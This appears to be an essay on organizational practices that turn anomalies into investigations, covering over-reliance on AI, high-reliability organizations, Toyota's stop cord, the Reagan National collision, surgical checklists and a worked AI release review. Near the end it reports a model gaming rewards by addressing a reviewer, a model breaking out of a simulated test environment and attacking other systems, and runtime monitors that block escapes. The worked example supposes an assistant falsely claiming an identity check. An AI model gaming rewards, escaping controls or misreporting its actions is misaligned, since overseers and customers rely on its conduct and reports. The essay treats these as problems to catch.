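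Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance more than showing people explanations of the AI's recommendations. People can read an explanation as passively as the recommendation itself, but a forcing step requires them to do something. However, people tended to trust and like the more effective designs less. People who enjoy demanding thought also benefited more than others, so the reviewers on a team who skim most often might improve the least.

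A forcing step can also make people reject good advice. Suppose an AI system makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right, and a forcing step raises the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers reject from 20 to 50 percent. The reviewers catch three more mistakes. If the step also raises the share of correct recommendations they reject from 5 to 10 percent, they reject 4.5 more correct ones. The step is then worthwhile only if accepting a wrong recommendation does more than 1.5 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, before counting the reviewers' time. At five minutes per recommendation, the step would take more than eight hours. A release team could save much of that time by using the step only for claims that would block the launch if they were false, such as "the assistant always checks identity."

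### Accountability for accuracy

All of these steps fail if people treat them as a formality, and accountability may give them a reason not to. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people in a flight simulation showed less automation bias when they were held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. People who expect to explain a decision need to know the evidence for it, and it would be embarrassing to cite only the summary if the raw records were available.

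The effect of accountability depends on what people must answer for and who will judge them. Reviewers have more reason to open the records if they must explain what they checked than if they must explain every delay, which encourages quick approval. If a reviewer knows that her manager wants to launch, approval is the easiest decision to justify. The juniors in Lee and colleagues' study were in a similar position because they thought the seniors controlled their bonus, although the seniors might have prevailed three to one even without that control.

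Accountability can also lead to under-reliance. If a company blames people for harmful launches but never for needless delays, a cautious reviewer will reject good advice to protect herself. Holding her responsible for her reasons as well as the outcome would reduce that incentive. Rewards may help too, but Shaw and Nave combined them with immediate feedback, which a release team rarely gets.

### How the remedies compare

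None of the remedies removes schedule pressure, and most of them take time that a hurried team may not want to spend.

| Remedy | Pressure it addresses | Best evidence | Known drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned devil's advocate | Pressure to agree | Schwenk's meta-analysis found better individual judgments | Less effective than authentic dissent, and can strengthen the original view |
| Authentic disagreement before discussion | Pressure to agree, and facts that only one member knows | Success rose from 7% to 26% with no member right at first, and was 62% with one right | Discussions took about 70% longer |
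| AI devil's advocate that opposes the AI's recommendation | Reliance on shared AI output | Accuracy rose by at most about 7 percentage points in one of two versions | No clear fall in over-reliance, and lower ratings of teammates |
| AI counterarguments in groups with unequal power | Deference to senior members | Juniors were more satisfied | No clear gain in psychological safety, and no test of decision quality |
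| AI that relays a junior's views | Fear of speaking | Juniors may have written more | Juniors felt less safe and less satisfied |
| AI facilitator | Uneven participation | Groups mentioned about three more of 30 facts | No better decisions, and more distracting than a human |
| Judgment recorded before seeing the AI's answer | Reliance on shared AI output | Indirect: expert quiz teams that answered first kept most of their correct answers | Takes time, and people may cling to a wrong first answer |
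| Other cognitive forcing functions | Accepting AI advice without thinking | Less over-reliance than with explanations | People liked and trusted the designs less, and may reject correct advice |
| Accountability for accuracy | Too little effort spent on checking | Less automation bias in a flight simulation | May encourage needless objections if only harmful launches bring blame |

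## Practices that turn an inconsistency into an investigation

Most of those remedies change what people do during or just before a meeting. The fifth reviewer's record also needs two days of investigation. Hospitals, airlines and car factories have tried for decades to make odd results trigger such investigations, so they have a lot of experience with it, but they have run few controlled tests.

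### High-reliability organizations

In 1984 the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that catastrophic accidents are unavoidable in sufficiently complex systems. Partly in response, Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others studied organizations, such as aircraft carriers and nuclear power plants, that run dangerous technology with few accidents. They called these high-reliability organizations.

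In *Managing the Unexpected*, Weick and Sutcliffe describe five habits of high-reliability organizations. Preoccupation with failure means encouraging people to report errors and treating a small lapse as a possible sign of weakness elsewhere. Reluctance to simplify means looking for evidence against the comfortable explanation and not explaining away an odd event to preserve an expectation. A reviewer who says "probably a test error" without looking has simplified in this sense. The other habits are close attention to daily operations, practice at recovering from surprises, and letting the person who knows the most decide, regardless of rank.

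Researchers chose these organizations because they had good records, so an organization with the same five habits and a bad accident would have been less likely to enter the sample.

Hospitals that adopted the habits on purpose offer a better test. *High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff* (Morales, Hilton and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies. In 32 American children's hospitals, serious safety events fell by 32 percent over three years, but there was no comparison group. The only study with one compared 18 US veterans' facilities that adopted the program with 121 that had not yet done so. Staff at the 18 reported more safety events. Recorded adverse events rose slightly at those facilities and fell at the others, and the two groups did not differ in serious events. The program therefore seems to increase reporting, but it is unclear whether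 it prevents serious harm, partly because serious events are so rare that a study could miss a real improvement.

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich (2018) argues in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* that powerful technology magnifies human error, so in high-risk uses the people and the AI system together must work as a high-reliability organization. Anyone should be able to raise an alarm and halt operations. News of an anomaly should spread through the whole organization instead of following a fixed reporting path, in the hope that it reaches someone who understands it. He would also have the AI system monitor the team for overconfidence and complacency, and let it halt operations too.

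Dietterich is arguing by analogy and offers no data on teams that work this way. His suggestion of combining diverse models to catch errors looks weaker now that several studies have found models from different developers making the same mistakes. What he says about not using AI where the surrounding organization can't be reliable holds up better, because it doesn't depend on the AI being a good monitor.

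### The right to stop the line

Toyota gives every assembly worker a cord to pull when something is wrong. Pulling it lights up a display board that alerts the person in charge. *The triumph of lean production*, a BBC report (Schifferes, 2007), gives the count as 2,000 pulls a week at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, and two a week at a new Ford truck plant in Michigan. It is very unlikely that Ford's workers met only a thousandth as many problems, so they probably left the cord alone for many of the problems they did meet.

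John Shook helped Toyota train American staff for a joint plant with General Motors in California. His MIT Sloan Management Review article, *How to Change a Culture*, describes what happens after a worker pulls the cord. A team leader comes to help within the worker's job cycle of about a minute. The line keeps moving to a fixed point and stops there only if the leader lets it. When General Motors managers asked whether Toyota really meant to give these workers the right to stop the line, Toyota answered that the workers would have an obligation to stop it.

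Shook contrasts this with a Detroit plant he visited in 1995. A worker there fitted the wrong part and noticed at once, but the car had already moved on, and the worker did nothing. The only way to call for help was to press a red button about 30 paces away, which would shut down the entire line, and the supervisor who came would probably not have been kind about it.

The California plant went from the worst quality in General Motors to the best in a year, with the same workforce. Toyota changed the training, the managers and the job design at the same time, so nobody can say how much the cord contributed to the improvement. Still, the Detroit story suggests why a right to stop a release may go unused. A reviewer who is only half sure will probably stay silent if her only other choice is to halt the whole launch. She needs an easy way to get someone to come and look.

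### Near misses and crew training

Aviation workers can report near misses to NASA. The agency's reporting system generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month from pilots, controllers, mechanics and others, according to NASA's *CALLBACK*. Reporting is voluntary and confidential. It is also non-punitive, so people have less reason to hide their own mistakes.

Reports can't prevent accidents by themselves. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter hit a passenger jet that was about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) then found records of 15,214 times helicopters and commercial aircraft had come close to each other near the airport between October 2021 and December 2024, or about 13 a day (FlightGlobal, 2025). The Washington Examiner's *NTSB* (2026) adds that 85 of the encounters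 were dangerously close, and that several tracking systems had recorded them but nobody had analyzed them together in a way that led to changes.

After an airplane came within 200 feet of a helicopter, a working group recommended moving or removing the helicopter route, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* (2026). The Federal Aviation Administration did neither. The NTSB named the agency's failure to review the data and act on recommendations as part of the probable cause. The 200-foot encounter was alarming on the day it happened. The count of 15,214 is harder to judge, because it looks damning in hindsight and a fair judgment would also need the counts from busy airports that never had a collision.

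In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, Homendy (2026) told Congress that a conflict alert sounded shortly before the crash. The controller on duty asked the helicopter crew whether they had the jet in sight, and they said yes. Relying on pilots to keep their distance had worked so often that a controller would find it harder to notice when it was failing. This controller was also handling 12 aircraft. Colleagues were available to take over the helicopters, but the tower's procedures gave no guidance on when to ask for relief. A rule that splits the job at a set number of aircraft would not have depended on him noticing that he was overloaded.

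Airlines also train crews to speak up and captains to listen, which is called crew resource management. *Crew resource management training effectiveness* (O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) combined 16 evaluations and found large effects on attitudes and behavior. *An evaluation of the effectiveness of the crew resource management programme* (O'Connor, Jones and colleagues, 2012) examined US naval aviation from 1997 to 2007. Aviators liked the training and knew its content, but there was no good evidence that it had changed the mishap rate.

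### Psychological safety and the number of reported errors

In the 1990s Amy Edmondson, who studies teams at Harvard, compared medication errors across eight hospital nursing units. She expected the better-led units to have fewer errors, but they had more on record. She attributed this to their nurses being more willing to report and discuss mistakes.

A count of reported errors depends on how many errors occur and what share of them gets reported. A unit that makes 20 errors and reports 80 percent of them records 16, while a unit that makes 30 and reports 30 percent records nine, so the second unit looks safer. The veterans' facilities may have recorded more adverse events because they reported a larger share of them, though the data can't exclude a real increase.

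Edmondson's better-known study, from 1999, covered 51 teams at a manufacturing company. Teams with more psychological safety were more likely to ask for help, discuss mistakes and seek feedback, and teams that did these things performed better. The study was observational, so good performance may also have made people feel safer. When a company starts logging odd test results, the log should grow at first, and a manager who rewards a short log will discourage people from reporting them.

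### Premortems

Psychological safety does little for reviewers who have no doubts to voice. The psychologist Gary Klein's premortem has them look for possible problems anyway. Before a project starts, its members imagine that it has already failed. Each privately writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, and then the leader collects the reasons one person at a time. In the release review, someone might write that the assistant paid an impostor because it had skipped the identity check. The reviewers would then know to look at the identity check records, even if all five think the product is fine.

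Klein wrote in 2007 that imagining an event as having already happened makes people 30 percent better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes. He was citing a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, who counted and classified the reasons people gave for an outcome but did not check whether those reasons were correct. Telling people that the outcome was certain affected their reasons more than setting it in the past or the future did. The experiment supports the idea that a premortem produces more concrete reasons.

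*Why smart teams still make poor decisions*, from APM, a British association for project managers, recommends assigning someone to argue that the plan has already failed. This small change from Klein's premortem is probably important, since it gives one devil's advocate a task that Klein gave to the whole team.

### Checklists that worked and checklists that didn't

Surgical checklists have the strongest evidence of any practice here, and the most puzzling. The World Health Organization's version has 19 items, which the team pauses to go through aloud before anesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. In 2009, Alex Haynes, Atul Gawande and colleagues reported that after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced it, deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent of patients and major complications from 11 to 7 percent.

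Ontario then told its hospitals to use checklists. In a 2014 study, David Urbach and colleagues compared surgical outcomes at 101 of them in the three months before and after each adopted a checklist. The death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 percent, but neither change was statistically significant. The data are consistent with a modest benefit, perhaps a fifth fewer deaths, but not with anything like the halving in the first study.

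The first study may have overestimated the benefit. It compared patients before and after the checklist without a control group, and staff knew researchers were watching. Ontario's hospitals also started with fewer deaths, so they had less to gain. But the checklist can apparently work in a rich country. When a trial in two Norwegian hospitals introduced it to surgical specialties in random order, complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 percent.

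A third explanation is that Ontario hospitals filled in the checklist without having the conversations it was meant to prompt. Hospitals had to report publicly how often they used the checklist, and they reported using it almost every time. But a nurse can tick 19 boxes while the surgeon scrubs in, and the statistics will look the same as if the team had stopped and talked.

The other cases fit this explanation. The part of a practice that outsiders can see, such as a cord, a form or a reporting website, is usually easy to set up. The response, such as Toyota's promise that a leader will come within a minute, is harder to provide, and a company can easily copy the visible part without it. The Detroit button and the reports from Reagan National both lacked that response. However, poor implementation can be used to excuse any practice that fails, so it explains a failure only if someone measures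 how a team uses the practice separately from its results. Ontario's self-reported figures did not provide that measurement.

### What AI companies had adopted by late 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic staff noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. The company treated this as a sign that the model was learning to game its rewards, threw away three days of training and changed the tasks.

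The company also tested its suspicion that flawed training tasks, which let a model cheat, had contributed to its models gaining unauthorized access to outside systems. It trained a model on 80 flawed tasks and put it through simulated security incidents. That model broke out of its simulated test environment and attacked other simulated systems, and none of the company's public models misbehaved to the same degree. Most organizations do much less to test a plausible explanation, but the result shows only that flawed tasks can produce such behavior, not that they did so in the real incidents.

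By August 2026, automated monitors at Anthropic were routinely reading raw transcripts of recent internal tests. A separate classifier monitored tests as they ran. If a model tried to escape, the classifier blocked the action, ended the task and alerted a person. The company was also tightening its criteria for dismissing flags, and it now requires flawed training tasks to pass a new review before reuse. People mostly see what the monitors pick out, so they may still miss faults that the monitors can't recognize.

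Anthropic brought in METR for outside review. It also asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to check before each evaluation that the environment is sealed, confirm that the task can be solved, and end any run that goes out of bounds. The company under review still chooses the reviewer and controls much of what the reviewer sees.

The people named as having authority to halt a release are senior executives. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for its safety policy made the release decision for Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI promised in 2025 to explicitly approve a model's behavior before each launch, but did not say who would approve it. Neither company describes a way for an ordinary tester to halt a release, as Toyota's workers can stop the assembly line by pulling a cord.

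Blameless reviews are common in software operations, where engineers write up an outage by asking what made the mistake easy rather than who made it. Both companies' published accounts likewise describe systems and decisions without naming culprits. Neither account includes a promise that an employee who reports her own error is safe from punishment, and someone may have been reprimanded privately before publication. The Americans who trained at Toyota said they had learned to ask "why" five times, whereas people at home asked "who". Shook adds that Toyota's trainers did call out anyone who kept repeating the same mistake, so even the model for this practice was not entirely blameless.

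### The release review, worked through

A company could combine these practices for the refund assistant roughly as follows.

Ten days before the launch, before anyone has seen results, the chair meets with an executive who can move the date, and they write down what would stop the release. One condition is any unexplained case in which the assistant reports an identity check it did not perform. They also agree on a fallback of launching with employees approving each refund. The fallback matters because people who see no acceptable way to act on bad news tend to explain it away.

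Next, the five reviewers split 300 random test records, 60 each, and write down a judgment before any of them opens the AI summary. If the fault occurs in 1 percent of runs, the chance that at least one of the 300 records contains it is about 95 percent. If a reviewer misses a faulty record 30 percent of the time, the chance that someone notices one is still about 88 percent. At two minutes a record, this takes each person two hours.

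Four of them then read the summary. The fifth gets the complete raw results instead and searches them however she likes. When the team meets, she checks the summary's claims against those results.

The team logs every mismatch. In one test run, the assistant told the customer it had checked an ID, but the test log shows no check. The entry describes this mismatch, names an engineer as owner and sets a deadline two days before the launch. The engineer has to find out whether the test software failed to record the check or the assistant made it up. The identity service's own log will show a request at that moment if the check happened, and none if it didn't. Rerunning the test once would settle little, because a fault that occurs once in 100 runs has a 99% chance of not appearing in the next one.

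To close the entry, the engineer has to write down the evidence that rules out the other explanation, and someone who isn't responsible for the launch date has to agree. Writing "probably a test error" isn't enough to close it. If the entry is still open at the deadline, the company uses the fallback. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to launch, whereas the night before Challenger's launch it fell on the engineers who wanted to delay.

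| Step | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| State beforehand what would stop the launch | Experience, mainly from accidents in which people changed a category or a deadline to keep a schedule |
| Write judgments before reading the summary | Experiments, but indirect ones: groups did better when members disagreed beforehand, and no study isolated the effect of answering first |
| Give one person the raw results | Calculation, and experience with faults in records that nobody had read |
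| Log each mismatch with an owner and a deadline | Experience, including the reports from Reagan National that nobody had to act on |
| Require a reason to close an item | Mostly experience, with some support from the flight simulation in which accountability for accuracy reduced automation bias |

Nobody has tested the whole sequence. A company could test it by planting a known fault in the records before some reviews and counting how often reviewers find it with each version of the procedure.

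### Alarm fatigue and rules for sorting

This procedure takes about 34 hours of work if the raw-data reviewer spends an extra day searching and the engineer needs two days. That is little time to spend on one serious fault. But several thousand test runs might produce 40 oddities, and two days on each would take one engineer 16 working weeks. A team that follows Weick and Sutcliffe's advice to take nothing for granted has no obvious point at which to stop investigating.

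Investigating too many alerts can also make people worse at spotting the real ones. Dietterich cites a police force in South Wales whose face recognition system found 234 wanted people at public events and raised 2,451 false alarms. An officer checking those alerts would be right to dismiss about ten of every 11, and could easily start dismissing the real matches too. Dietterich thought careful procedures might handle the false alarms at an event, but not when an officer is facing someone believed to be armed.

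Toyota saves time by making the first response small. If a leader spent one minute on each of the 2,000 weekly pulls at Georgetown, the plant would use about 33 hours a week. A release team can also start with a small response. A possible false identity check deserves the full two-day delay even if it is very probably a test error. A misspelled refund email does less harm than a two-day delay, so it doesn't justify one even if the team is certain the error is real.

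Nobody can estimate such chances well at four in the afternoon with 40 items on a list, so a team needs cruder rules:

- Anything that would meet a stopping condition if it were real gets an owner the same day, however unlikely it looks.
- Everything else gets 15 minutes. If nobody has an explanation by then, it stays on the log with a date after the launch.
- Three oddities of the same kind count as one serious one. Nearly all the encounters at Reagan National were tolerable one at a time, and the number of them was the warning.
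- Someone reopens a random sample of closed items each month. If 20 reopened items all turn out to have been closed correctly, the true share of wrong closures could still be as high as 14 percent, so one clean month proves little.

These rules are based on arithmetic and experience, not on trials. They also give people new ways to cheat. A manager under pressure can move an item out of the first group, as NASA's managers declined to classify the October foam loss as an anomaly, so the person who sorts the log should not also be responsible for the launch date. And if whoever finds an oddity also has to investigate it, each entry takes two days of her time, and she will learn to report fewer.

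A company that ships changes every day can't spend 34 hours on each. It could keep the full procedure for large changes and use only the stopping conditions for small ones. But size is a poor guide to risk. For example, OpenAI had expected the sycophantic GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle.
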